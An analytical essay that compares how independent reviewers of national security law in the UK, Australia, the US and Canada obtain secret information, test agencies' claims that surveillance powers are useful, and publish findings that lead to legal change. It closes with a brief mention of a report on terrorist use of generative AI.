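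Under Australia's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010*, the monitor can order any person to hand over information or documents, or summon them to give evidence on oath. The monitor must give at least 14 days' notice. A person who refuses without a "reasonable excuse" can be imprisoned or fined. The risk of self-incrimination is the only reasonable excuse the Act lists, so an agency's lawyers could argue that other reasons also qualify.

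The same Act also protects witnesses. An official who answers a formal demand from the monitor commits no offence under Australia's secrecy laws. This protection does not cover an official who volunteers the same facts in conversation, so even a willing witness may prefer a summons. The monitor does use these powers, and INSLM recorded a private hearing under the summons section on 11 March 2025. That December, the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* widened the range of laws the monitor can review and added a clause protecting the monitor from outside direction. The monitor's Act still contains the information powers.

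PCLOB's statute gives the board access to all relevant executive branch records, including classified ones, and lets it interview staff. If the board thinks an agency has unreasonably refused a request, it reports this to the agency's head, who must then ensure the board gets what it needs. There is no further step if the agency's head is the one refusing.

The board cannot issue a subpoena, a binding legal demand for evidence. A majority of its members can ask the Attorney General to issue one, but only against people or organisations outside the executive branch. The Attorney General has 30 days to issue the subpoena or explain in writing why not, and must notify the House and Senate judiciary committees of any refusal. The board therefore depends on a member of the president's cabinet to get records from, for example, an unwilling telephone company. Without a quorum, the board probably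 cannot make the request.

On paper, Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has the broadest right to government information. The *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019) entitles it to any information that a federal department holds or controls, including confidential legal advice, with one exception. Department staff must provide explanations as well as documents. NSIRA itself decides what is relevant to a review, so a department can't withhold a file by calling it irrelevant. The right also overrides any other Act that conflicts with it, whereas the American board can see classified information only where this is "consistent with applicable law".

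The Canadian Act lets NSIRA summon witnesses and compel them to give evidence on oath only when it investigates a complaint. It cannot do so when it reviews a programme, even one that affects millions of people.

| Body | Documents | Questions | What the statute puts out of reach | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRTL (UK) | No statutory right | No statutory right | Nothing specified | Reviewer can tell Parliament or the press |
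| INSLM (Australia) | From any person, by written notice | To any person, by summons and on oath | Nothing specified, but a person may have a reasonable excuse | Up to six months in prison, a fine or both |
| PCLOB (US) | All relevant executive-branch records | Interviews, statements and public testimony from federal staff | Covert action | Head of the agency must ensure access; Attorney General can subpoena outsiders |
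| NSIRA (Canada), in reviews | Anything a department holds or controls | Explanations from the department's head or staff | Cabinet confidences | No summons; NSIRA can criticise the department publicly |

### Canada's access disputes

NSIRA's broad right has not guaranteed prompt access. Its internal records described "long-standing and systemic difficulties" in reviewing the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's signals intelligence agency. NSIRA released the records to Bill Robinson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, under Canada's access to information law. The records attributed the problems partly to "a larger culture of resisting and impeding the efficient progress of review activities", according to CKPG Today's *‘Systemic difficulties’ hampered review of Canada’s cyberspy service*. NSIRA still complained of "institutional resistance" in December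 2025, Malone reported in *6 years on, Canada’s intelligence watchdog says it still struggles to access government documents* (2025).

These complaints give only the reviewer's side, but NSIRA has also published some evidence in the agencies' favour. It monitors how completely and accurately each department answers its requests, and publishes a judgement of its responsiveness. In a review of how federal departments disclose security information to one another, NSIRA found that CSE had met its expectations for responsiveness, as had the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, the federal police, the border agency and the foreign ministry. The immigration department met them only partially, because of long delays.

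CSE may find it easier to hand over records of disclosures than to explain its own secret operations. Some delays have innocent causes, since someone with clearance has to find the files and usually has other work. An outsider can rarely tell these delays from obstruction in a single case. The published ratings help because a department that is late in every review will find it hard to keep blaming its workload.

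The Canadian Act entitles NSIRA to access "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. In practice, when a department is slow, NSIRA has to complain in public, much as the British reviewer does.

### Cabinet papers, live operations and foreign intelligence

Most of the limits in these laws apply to what a reviewer may publish, and only a few to what a reviewer may read. A secret document can therefore change a reviewer's conclusion even if the published report cannot mention it.

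Cabinet papers are the only material NSIRA may not read. The usual justification is that ministers will speak frankly to each other only if outsiders cannot see the record. But the exclusion makes it hard for NSIRA to establish why ministers approved a programme. It can see what an agency did and what its lawyers advised, but perhaps not what officials told ministers before the approval. The Australian Act does not expressly stop the monitor from reading cabinet papers, but the monitor must leave their contents out of the version of a report that goes to Parliament.

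Agencies have good reason to limit who knows about a live operation, since a leak could warn a suspect or endanger an informant. Australian law still lets the monitor ask about past, current and planned operations, provided that any hearing on them is private. The United States is stricter about covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the government hides its role. In December 2015 Congress amended PCLOB's statute so that it gives the board no access to information about covert action. Since the president approves covert actions, a president can keep some programmes from the board by running them as covert action.

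Agencies share intelligence with foreign allies on the understanding that the recipient will not pass it on without the supplier's consent, a rule that British officials call the control principle. If an independent reviewer counts as an outsider, an agency can withhold a file and blame its ally. The Canadian Act prevents this by making no exception for foreign material. The Interim Committee of Parliamentarians on National Security recorded that the law governing the committee that NSIRA replaced also allowed the spy agency to withhold only cabinet confidences. Under both laws, Canada has remained in the Five Eyes, its intelligence-sharing network with the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. In Australia, the monitor can read foreign material but cannot publish it if the foreign government objects.

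Allies seem able to tolerate one more person with security clearance reading the secret material they share. They worry more about publication, and in 2012 the British government cited that worry to argue for more secrecy in the courts.

### The secret-evidence debate of 2012–13

In October 2011 the government proposed to extend closed material procedures to civil claims for damages against the state and to some challenges to deportation or exclusion from Britain. In a closed material procedure, the judge considers evidence that only people with security clearance may see, so the person suing the government never sees it. A security-cleared lawyer, the special advocate, represents that person's interests but cannot take instructions from them once the closed stage begins.

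The plan was outside Anderson's statutory duties, but he knew the procedure because courts already used it for some of the powers he reviewed. In January 2012 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked him for evidence. Two of the government's claims depended on secrets that the committee could not see. The first was that courts could not fairly decide some civil cases without a closed procedure. The second was that American agencies were nervous because British courts had taken on a power to disclose American material against American wishes.

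Anderson requested briefings on the first claim, but they did not answer all his questions and gave him too little information to reach a definite view, as he told the committee in a memorandum on 26 January. He could not tell whether the security establishment was being too cautious or the government lacked the evidence for its case. The second possibility was awkward for ministers, who were about to ask Parliament for a new law.

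His comments seem to have persuaded the government, which gave him unrestricted access to seven cases. He read all the secret material and discussed it with the departments and agencies involved, and with the independent barristers who represented them. By 19 March, less than eight weeks after his first memorandum, he had sent the committee his conclusion.

He cautiously supported the government. He thought it was better to have a closed procedure available for a small category of national security claims, despite its faults. He could not say how many such claims there were, and seven files were hardly enough to establish the number. The committee did not accept his view uncritically, but it influenced the debates that followed.

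On the second claim, Anderson first questioned British agencies and prosecutors. Sceptical campaigners and parliamentarians wanted more evidence, so he went to Washington and spoke to senior lawyers and officials at the White House, the Justice and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The committee questioned him on his return and accepted that American agencies were nervous about the disclosure of intelligence they had shared. The people he met had an interest in giving that impression, and their nervousness did not prove an actual loss of intelligence, but the committee had no better way to check.

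Anderson also told the government that it was asking for too much. He thought it essential that the judge, rather than one side, decide whether a case needed a closed procedure. He also wanted the law to recognise that people suing the government might sometimes have reason to request one. The committee agreed, and the opposition supported amendments along these lines. The amendments became part of the Justice and Security Act 2013 after the government suffered some defeats and made concessions.

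By Anderson's count, 31 parliamentarians cited his evidence 87 times during the debates on the bill. About half the citations concerned his conclusions on classified matters, which few people in Parliament could have checked. The citation count doesn't directly measure his influence, and Anderson complained that politicians tend to quote a reviewer's reports selectively. But Lord Wallace, one of the ministers responsible for the bill, said Anderson had helped persuade the government to change its position on several issues.

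### When convention is enough

Anderson gained full access by convention in 2012, but only after a public complaint and in unusually favourable circumstances. The government wanted Parliament to pass a bill and could not easily ignore an independent reviewer who doubted the case for it. The committee had given him a place to complain. He could also see that the briefings were inadequate and explain this without revealing secrets.

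Most reviews concern powers that an agency already has, so the agency has less to gain from the reviewer's approval. A late reply to a routine request is also not newsworthy. A reviewer can credibly threaten to tell Parliament about a serious refusal, but not about many small delays. For the kind of delays NSIRA describes, a fixed deadline and a penalty for missing it would probably help more than a broader right to documents.

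Legal compulsion is also useful against people who have no continuing relationship with the reviewer. A private company that runs a system for an agency may not care what the reviewer thinks of it. Of the four reviewers, only the Australian monitor can send such a company a binding demand directly. In reviews, the Canadian reviewer has a right only to information that departments hold or control. Anyone reviewing a state body that tests AI models would face the same problem with the models' developers.

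A formal demand has drawbacks too. A witness who arrives with a lawyer after 14 days' notice will probably say less than an official talking freely in an office. Anderson held no formal evidence sessions and relied on many informal conversations. An Australian court also seems very unlikely to send the head of an intelligence agency to prison for withholding a file, though the possibility gives the agency's lawyers a reason to advise cooperation. A reviewer is probably best off having the legal power to demand evidence but asking informally first.

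Neither approach helps much with a document the reviewer has never heard of, because the reviewer has to know roughly what to ask for. Most of what a new reviewer knows about an agency's files comes from the agency.

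## Testing what an agency says

An agency that wants to keep a power will usually give a reviewer examples of the power's success. The examples may be true but prove little, because the agency might have got the same result another way or left out the many times the power achieved nothing. Two published reviews show in detail how to test such claims. David Anderson examined four British surveillance powers in 2016 and largely supported them. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) examined an American programme in 2014 and found it had minimal value. The two reviews covered different powers, but they also used different tests of usefulness.

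### The question in the Bulk Powers Review

In 2016 Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill, which covered the powers of MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ to collect data in bulk. Bulk collection takes in large quantities of data, much of it about people whom nobody suspects of anything. The civil liberties group Liberty (2016) recounted how campaigners, the opposition and a parliamentary committee pressed for an independent check. The government then asked Anderson to review the case for four powers:

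- Bulk interception: GCHQ collects communications, mainly those of people overseas, as they cross networks, and then filters and searches them.
- Bulk acquisition: phone and internet companies hand over records of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said.
- Bulk equipment interference: GCHQ hacks into devices on a large scale to find targets it cannot yet name.
- Bulk personal datasets: the agencies keep and search databases about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to them.

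Ministers asked Anderson only about the "operational case" for these powers. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), he took this to mean whether the powers produced useful results and whether other methods could have produced the same ones. Ministers left Parliament to decide whether the powers were proportionate, meaning whether the benefits justified the intrusion into privacy. Anderson later wrote that he would have refused to rule on proportionality anyway, because he thought his office's reputation depended on keeping to conclusions that followed from evidence.

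Because the question was narrow, the answer was easy to misread. When the report came out, Theresa May, by then prime minister, said in a statement from the UK Government (2016) that the report showed the powers were crucially important and that it was "vital that we retain them". Anderson had found most of the powers very useful but had not advised Parliament to keep them. He had warned against automatically passing every useful power into law, because "that way lies a police state".

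### Putting the agencies to proof

In human rights law, a state that intrudes on someone's privacy has to justify it. Anderson adopted this rule and required the agencies to prove from scratch that their powers worked, even where judges and parliamentarians with security clearance had already said they did. A gap in the evidence therefore counted against the agencies.

Anderson also decided what would count as useful before he looked at the cases. Arrests and foiled plots are easy to count, but much intelligence work comes earlier, when nobody yet knows whether there is a plot. The government's own paper on the powers used overlapping categories, so he had the agencies agree on a better scheme, which divided their work into identifying a possible threat, understanding it and acting on it. He counted a power as useful if it had contributed significantly to any of these. This test is realistic,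 because analysts nearly always combine several sources, but it is also fairly easy to meet, since ruling out a false lead could be enough.

The government gave Anderson three months. He chose three people who already had clearance and whose skills covered different parts of the job. Bob Nowill, a former GCHQ director of technology, could tell whether a technical explanation made sense. Gordon Meldrum, a former director of intelligence at the National Crime Agency, knew from experience which kinds of lead help an investigator. Cathryn McGahey was a barrister who had challenged secret evidence in court as a special advocate. Nowill had left GCHQ by 2005, but a critic could object that he was judging a former employer. Anderson thought the review could not have challenged GCHQ properly without someone who knew its secret systems.

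The team questioned about 85 officials, most of them at GCHQ, and watched analysts work on current operations. The agencies presented about 60 case studies. For many of these, the team read the intelligence reports that analysts had written at the time and questioned people who had worked on the operation. Such reports are better evidence than later summaries because their authors were not trying to persuade a reviewer.

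However, the team checked some cases more closely than others. GCHQ supplied 13 cases of bulk interception, and the team saw the underlying documents for nine. Anderson already knew two of the others from *A Question of Trust*, his 2015 report on surveillance law. MI6 summarised 24 cases involving personal datasets, and the team examined seven in detail.

Anderson also asked for internal papers in which the agencies had discussed how useful the powers were, including any that would hurt their case. The agencies told him that nobody had asked for such papers before, but they gave him a large number without redactions. In one, GCHQ acknowledged shortcomings in its hacking techniques, and others described operations that had accidentally crashed the target's computer. Papers like these are valuable because officials wrote them to make decisions, but a reviewer still has to ask what each one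 was for. GCHQ itself told Anderson's team that it had written one glowing account of bulk interception during a spending round.

The agencies provided much less evidence about failures. Managers said success rates were hard to measure because an analyst whose search fails will keep trying until something works. No agency counted failed searches of its personal datasets. Anderson suspected that the agencies had never thought to measure the value of bulk interception because it had seemed so obvious to them. The official overseers did publish error counts, such as 60 for all kinds of interception in 2014, but these errors were mostly technical faults and human mistakes. The counts do not show how often a correct search found nothing useful.

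### Comparing alternatives

For each case, the team asked whether the agency could have got the same result less intrusively. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, GCHQ used bulk interception to locate the hostages within 72 hours and then learn that their lives were in immediate danger. A warrant aimed at one person's communications would not have been practical. Anderson concluded that without the bulk power, one or more hostages would very probably have died before a rescue. After terrorist attacks in France, the agencies had to sort through about 1,600 leads, and asking foreign phone companies about each one would have taken too long.

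Other comparisons were less dramatic. MI6 admitted that it could recruit agents without bulk personal datasets, as it had for many years. But without them it might have to send an existing agent to confirm someone's identity, which could take weeks and put the agent in danger.

Liberty argued that targeted methods would have worked in some of the cases the government had published. In one case, it thought GCHQ could have found a group of extremists by starting with known suspects and tracing their contacts. Anderson, who had read the secret file, disagreed. The extremists were switching between different ways of communicating, so tracing their contacts would not have led to the unknown email address that mattered. Liberty could not have taken this into account because the government's public summary had left it out. A reviewer with access can use such details to test an argument, but the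 public has to take the reviewer's answer on trust.

Anderson's verdicts, with the main evidence for each, were as follows.

| Power | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | 13 cases; just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on it | Proven, and vital across GCHQ's work |
| Bulk acquisition | 25 cases from MI5 and one from GCHQ; about 5% of GCHQ's reports drew on it | Proven, mainly for fast and complex searches |
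| Bulk equipment interference | No uses yet; two real cases of a related hacking power and several invented ones | A distinct case, but not yet proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | Seven MI6 cases in detail and a selection from MI5 | Proven, mainly for identifying people from partial details |

Anderson's verdict on bulk equipment interference is hard to reconcile with the strict burden of proof. Because nobody had used the power, he had no direct evidence that it worked and had to reason from similar and hypothetical operations. He called for very considerable caution, partly because hacking on this scale could do lasting damage to networks. A stricter reviewer might have said only that the agencies had not proved their case.

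### What hand-picked cases can prove

The main weakness of the review is that the agencies chose the cases. In 2015 MI5 made 20,042 applications to search the communications records it had acquired in bulk. It presented 25 cases to Anderson's team, not all from that year. If these were its best cases, they show that the power is sometimes very useful, but not how often.

Anderson asked for internal papers and figures on use because he knew that a few success stories would not be enough. He also acknowledged that he had seen only a small sample of the agencies' work. But if the figures show that half of GCHQ's reports draw on bulk interception, this may not mean the tool is necessary, because analysts naturally rely on whatever tool they have.

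Random sampling would have helped. A reviewer could pick 100 of MI5's applications by number and ask what each search found and what happened next. The answers would give a rough success rate based on cases that MI5 had not chosen. The review was delivered two months after it was announced, which left little time for this, but a standing reviewer could take a sample every year.

Anderson did not try to weigh the powers' benefits against their financial cost either. He had no evidence on whether spending the money on, for example, extra police would have done more good.

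The government published the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) without changes, redactions or a secret annex, according to the review itself. Anyone can therefore check its reasoning and admitted gaps, but not the files behind its case summaries.

### PCLOB and the twelve success stories

Hand-picked cases are much stronger evidence when they fail than when they succeed. If an agency presents its best examples and they turn out to be weak, the rest are unlikely to be better. In 2014, PCLOB reviewed examples of this kind and found them weak.

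In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The NSA relied on Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Act's provision on obtaining business records. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. If analysts had reasonable grounds to link a number to terrorism, they could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further.

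To defend its surveillance, the intelligence community compiled a list of 54 cases in which either the telephone records programme or Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications, had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) explains how the board tested them. Members had classified briefings, read secret documents, watched a demonstration at the NSA and sent the agencies follow-up questions. For each case, they tried to establish exactly what the records had added and whether a narrower request to a telephone company would have provided the same information. The board let the agencies check its draft analysis for factual errors, but did not show them its conclusions.

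The board then sorted the twelve cases by what the records had achieved. Some cases fell into more than one category.

| Possible benefit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection | 5 |
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
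| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

Officials defending the NSA's telephone records programme had often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered the plot by intercepting emails from the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The telephone records later supplied a number for one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the man, and the records played no part in stopping the attack.

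The strongest case was that of Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. The records linked his number indirectly to one in Somalia that the NSA was watching, and the FBI reopened an old investigation of him. In 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending money to the militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, because his number had come up in other investigations.

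The board learned most by comparing the NSA's contribution with what the FBI had found itself. In nearly every case where the NSA's records provided details about a suspect, the FBI already had the same information from other sources. The board could not have learned this from the NSA's files alone. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome, and a majority of the board recommended ending it.

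Critics of the British powers cited this verdict, but Anderson argued that it did not apply to Britain's powers. He thought the power to acquire communications records was different in nature, and he pointed out that bulk interception closely resembled Section 702, which PCLOB had found valuable. His answer is reasonable, but he and PCLOB also judged usefulness by different tests. Under Anderson's test, the five cases that ruled out an American connection might have counted as successes. PCLOB accepted that they had some value, but doubted that this could justify collecting everyone's telephone records. Its statute required it to weigh security against liberty, which Anderson's terms of reference did not allow him to do.

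### Why reviewers with the same access disagree

Two of PCLOB's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, saw the same evidence on the telephone programme as the majority but dissented from parts of the report. Brand thought it wrong to judge a preventive tool by whether it had already stopped an attack. She saw its main benefit as making the records available at once if another large plot emerged. The majority compared this to valuing a burglar alarm before any break-in, but replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot or of the failed attacks on an airliner in 2009 and Times Square in 2010.

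Brand had a point. Large attacks are rare, so seven years without a clear success may not prove much. But her argument could be used to defend almost any programme indefinitely, because it includes no standard for what would count as evidence against the programme. A reviewer who hears this argument should ask the agency to state in advance what result would show that the power is not worth keeping.

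Cook agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as it then stood, justified the risks to privacy. But she thought the majority had defined success too narrowly, and that helping investigators set priorities and confirm other intelligence was also valuable. She wanted the agencies to develop measures of how well their programmes worked compared with other tools. Two years later, Anderson found that the British agencies had hardly begun to do this for bulk interception.

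PCLOB divided again in September 2023, over Section 702. All five members thought the programme valuable. Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc wanted a court to approve searches of the collected material for information about Americans. Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno thought requiring court approval would harm the programme too much, and they gave more weight to what such searches had achieved. The members disagreed mostly about how much intrusion the benefits could justify, and more access would not have settled that. A board can publish both sides of such an argument, while a single reviewer has to choose one. Williams, who had been in the minority, was the only member left after the dismissals of January 2025.

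### When the answer is false

The success stories that PCLOB examined were misleading but not exactly false. More seriously, MI5 gave false evidence in a case about one of its agents, a violent neo-Nazi known in court as X. In 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying him. An MI5 witness said that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying whether X was an agent. In fact, an MI5 officer had told a BBC reporter that X was an agent, while trying to persuade the reporter to drop a story. MI5 repeated the false account in later proceedings that X's former partner brought. It apologised in 2025, after the BBC produced evidence of what the officer had said.

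An internal MI5 investigation and a review by an outside lawyer both concluded that nobody had lied. In July 2025 the High Court found serious procedural failings in both inquiries and refused to rely on their conclusions. The judges wanted the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, to investigate. They put off deciding whether to begin contempt of court proceedings.

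The falsehood came out because somebody outside MI5 had taken part in the conversation and could prove what was said. Reviewers of secret programmes seldom have such a witness. Anderson spoke to the heads of counter-terrorism policing and the National Crime Agency, but found that even experienced users of intelligence tend not to know how the agencies obtained it. PCLOB could compare the NSA's account with the FBI's, and also spoke to companies that had supplied the records. If there is no outside record, a reviewer can read the files first, then interview the officials who did the work separately from the managers who present it. This makes an inaccurate account harder to maintain, though it will not reliably expose a careful lie.

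### A checklist for claims of usefulness

These questions apply to any agency that says a secret power or tool works.

- Who picked the cases? The reviewer should choose some at random from the agency's own log, and the report should state how many cases came from each source.
- Does a record from the time exist? If the agency offers only a later summary, the reviewer should count the case as an unconfirmed claim and say so in the report.
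- Did the reviewer ask for negative results? These include searches that found nothing, operations that did harm and internal papers that doubted the tool. If the agency does not count its failures, it should start before the next review.
- What was the alternative? The reviewer should name a specific one and compare its speed, danger and intrusiveness in that case, preferably with evidence from another agency that was working on it.

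## Publishing findings and getting laws changed

A British reviewer can only recommend changes, so the law changes only if other people read the report and act on it. The government first checks the draft for secrets. The Home Secretary then formally presents ("lays") the report before Parliament and later publishes a response. Some recommendations become clauses in a bill. At each stage, officials can delay or weaken a recommendation without openly rejecting it.

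### From draft to publication

Jonathan Hall normally gave the Home Secretary a draft of his annual report each November so that officials could check it for secrets and factual mistakes. Publication was supposed to follow early the next year, according to *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026). This stage used to be much quicker. Anderson wrote that in his first three years the government always published his reports within three weeks of receiving them, and spent that time on security checks, briefing ministers and printing. He once had to remind it that it had promised Parliament to publish promptly.

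The pre-publication check lets a department see criticism of itself before the public does. Officials can reasonably object that a sentence would expose an informant or that a figure is wrong, but they may also ask for softer wording or describe an embarrassing passage as sensitive. A reviewer therefore has to accept corrections of fact but keep the final say over conclusions, as PCLOB did with its 2014 report.

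Anderson wrote single reports meant for publication in full, instead of secret reports with public summaries. The only report he wrote as reviewer that remains wholly unpublished is an urgent 2014 paper on restrictions for terrorism suspects. He regretted that it was not published, both for the public's sake and because a reviewer may need to prove that the advice was politically neutral and based on evidence. A single version also lets ministers and their critics argue from the same text, and prevents ministers from hinting that a secret annex supports the government.

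This practice leaves out some detail, and Anderson did not always follow it. He put one recommendation from *A Question of Trust* in a private letter to the prime minister. When the Home Office commissioned Hall to review state threats in 2024, the terms of reference allowed a classified annex if he needed one.

Once the checks are over, the Home Secretary must lay the annual terrorism report before Parliament "as soon as" she is satisfied that it will not prejudice a criminal case. The law sets no fixed deadline. Departments do not always announce publication in advance, and Hall wrote on the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Reports* page that he tried to alert readers on Twitter.

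### What delay costs

The Australian monitor submitted his second report in December 2012. The prime minister released it in May 2013, on the day of the federal budget, when political journalists were busy covering the budget. That November the monitor complained of "no apparent response" to any of his 21 recommendations. Four months later a new government introduced a bill to abolish the office.

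British reviewers have had answers, but sometimes slow ones.

| Report | Reached the government | Published | Government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian monitor's second report | December 2012 | May 2013 | None apparent by November 2013 |
| Anderson on the Terrorism Acts in 2011 | Within three weeks of publication | June 2012 | March 2013 |
| Hall on the Terrorism Acts in 2023 | Probably November 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
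| Hall on state threats laws in 2024 | By May 2025 | December 2025 | Promised, but with no date |

The slow responses were to reports the government had already cleared for publication, so secrecy does not explain them. The Treasury, which ran the asset-freezing laws, always answered Anderson within weeks. The Home Office took nine months to produce a nine-page reply to a 140-page report, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the quality of its replies. Hall regretted the late publication of two annual reports in a row. The first came out in November 2024, about a year after he would normally have delivered it, though that year's general election and change of government may explain part of the delay.

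A late report can miss the decision it might have influenced. In 2025 the government banned the protest group Palestine Action under terrorism law. The ban drew attention to the part of the legal definition of terrorism that covers serious damage to property, which Hall analysed in his report on 2024. According to *UK watchdog says counterterrorism law could hit protests, free speech* (Tabahriti, 2026), he warned that using counterterrorism powers against activist groups risked stretching those powers beyond their purpose and blurring the line between protest and threats to national security. Parliament received the report in April 2026, when the ban was already in force.

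Hall also commented sooner by giving frequent interviews and writing short notes on bills while Parliament was still debating them. In his *Note on Sentencing Bill 2025 and State Threats Offenders* (2025), written as Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation for the Commons' final debate on that bill, he saw little reason to treat everyone convicted of a state threats offence like a terrorist offender. Such a note reaches MPs in time to be useful, but it cannot contain a year's evidence on how officials have used a power.

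Anderson had suggested that Britain consider a statutory time limit for laying reports before Parliament, an idea he took from the Australian Act. The Australian limit did not prevent the five-month wait in 2012–13. A stricter limit would count calendar days, because parliaments can go weeks without sitting, and would also cover the government's response.

### *A Question of Trust* and the 2016 Act

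Anderson's most influential report came out of a political deal to pass an emergency law in 2014. In April of that year, the European Union's highest court struck down the directive that had required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. British police relied on those records, and in July the government wanted a replacement law within days. The Conservative Home Secretary, Theresa May, needed the votes of her Liberal Democrat partners and the Labour opposition to pass it. The parties agreed that the new Act would expire at the end of 2016 and that Anderson would advise on what should follow.

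The expiry date probably helped him as much as anything he wrote. Ministers can ignore an ordinary report, but here Parliament had to pass a new law or the police would lose a tool that all the main parties wanted them to have.

Home Office officials advised Anderson to interpret the task narrowly, since Parliament was unlikely to have time for a large bill. He ignored the advice and wrote 306 pages on the whole of surveillance law. He delivered the report on 6 May 2015, the day before a general election, so that nobody could accuse him of tailoring his conclusions to the winner. He called the existing law "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates" and wanted Parliament to write a new one from scratch. His main proposals were much more openness, approval of warrants by judges, and one strong oversight body in place of several weak ones. He did not propose adding any new powers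 or removing any that the agencies already used.

The report made 125 recommendations. By Anderson's account, the government gave effect to the overwhelming majority of them in the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act departed from his advice in at least two important ways, and he had doubts about a third:

- He wanted judges to authorise warrants. The Act keeps the minister's role and adds a judge's approval, an arrangement known as the double lock.
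- The Act lets the government require companies to keep internet connection records, which show the online services a device has connected to. Anderson had found the evidence for this power inadequate. The government later improved its evidence and presented it to parliamentary committees.
- He had recommended rigorous procedures for access to communications data that the agencies obtain through bulk warrants. He questioned whether the Act provides them in every case.

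The double lock came from a separate review by a panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. The panel, which included former intelligence chiefs and a campaigning journalist, otherwise largely agreed with Anderson. He thought its support, a friendly press and the approval of judges and MPs had all helped get his proposals into a bill. Requiring a judge's approval could easily have made the package unacceptable to ministers, who had until then authorised warrants alone.

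### How thirteen features of the port power changed

Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 lets police stop travellers at ports and airports to find out whether they are terrorists. When Anderson became reviewer in 2011, officers could hold someone for up to nine hours without suspecting them of anything, and a traveller who refused to answer questions committed a crime. That year he listed 14 features of the power that he thought the government should review and put out to public consultation. By 2016, 13 of them had changed.

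Review alone achieved only part of this. After Anderson asked twice, the Home Secretary agreed to a consultation but limited it to six changes that did not address the main problems. One was that police claimed a right to copy and keep the contents of travellers' phones without suspicion or a warrant. Anderson publicised the practice, newspapers covered it, and after he raised it again in 2013 the government amended a bill already before Parliament. Most MPs and journalists still took little notice.

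In August 2013, police at Heathrow used Schedule 7 to detain David Miranda, whom they suspected of carrying secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the power 16 times in one day. Two parliamentary committees examined the power, and MPs tabled more amendments. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a stricter test of suspicion than Anderson did for the more intrusive uses. Anderson may have favoured a less strict test because he had spent so much time watching port officers at work.

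The courts also contributed. In November 2013 the High Court held that a detained traveller may have a solicitor present during questioning, and the government changed police practice and its bill. All sides in the case had relied on the reviewer's reports.

Earlier reports had the opposite effect. In 2011 a judge refused to let a traveller challenge the port power in court, partly because Lord Carlile's annual reports had confirmed that it was effective and needed. Anderson took this as a warning that independent review can act as "a veil" that protects a power from other scrutiny.

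### Why a count of accepted recommendations misleads

In his first term Anderson made 12 recommendations about the procedures for freezing terrorists' assets, and the Treasury promptly adopted every one. He counted these among the matters, out of the public eye and often technical, on which a government will simply take a reviewer's advice. The changes to port powers affected far more people, but his success there is harder to measure, because he had asked for a review of 14 features rather than 14 particular changes, and because judges, MPs and the Miranda case all contributed to the result.

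A reviewer could get a high acceptance rate by recommending only what ministers already intended to do. Anderson sometimes made recommendations that he fully expected the government to refuse. For example, he recommended that people arrested under the Terrorism Act be able to apply for bail, and the government refused. Other recommendations were addressed to the police or expressed long-term hopes.

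His 2016 review of bulk surveillance made one recommendation, for a panel of independent experts to advise on changing technology, and Parliament put it into the Act. But the review mattered mainly because it found that most of the powers were useful. Parliament did not challenge this finding, and the bill went ahead.

A count also misses laws that never pass. In 2015 the Home Office showed Anderson a draft Counter-Extremism Bill, which would have allowed coercive orders against loosely defined "extremist activity". He privately sent the Home Secretary his objections and published 15 questions for MPs to ask if such a bill appeared. The government announced the bill in two successive Queen's Speeches, then dropped it without publishing it. Anderson was relieved but claimed no particular credit, since others who saw the draft had probably disliked it too.

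Sometimes a government follows a reviewer's advice only long afterwards, and for other reasons. In 1987 Viscount Colville recommended that Parliament let the power to exclude people from parts of the United Kingdom lapse. About ten years later a new Home Secretary was inclined to let it lapse, although John Rowe, the reviewer at the time, still thought it useful. When the government cut back several terrorism powers between 2010 and 2012, Anderson gave most of the credit to the manifestos of the two coalition parties.

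Anderson wrote in 2014 that it would be interesting to test reviewers' claims of influence over the previous 35 years. That year, Jessie Blackbourn published an empirical study of the British and Australian reviewers as an alternative to control by the courts, and Anderson relied on her research for the dates of the Australian delay. The figures on asset-freezing, port powers and the 2016 Act are his own, so they are useful but come from an interested party. He recognised this when he wrote that former reviewers should leave appraisals of their work to others.

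### Hall's proposal on generative AI

Hall chose AI as the theme of his report on 2023, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025). He considered seven ways in which terrorists might exploit generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. He found existing law adequate where someone builds or uses such a system to help an attack. The hardest case was a chatbot that radicalises a lone user.

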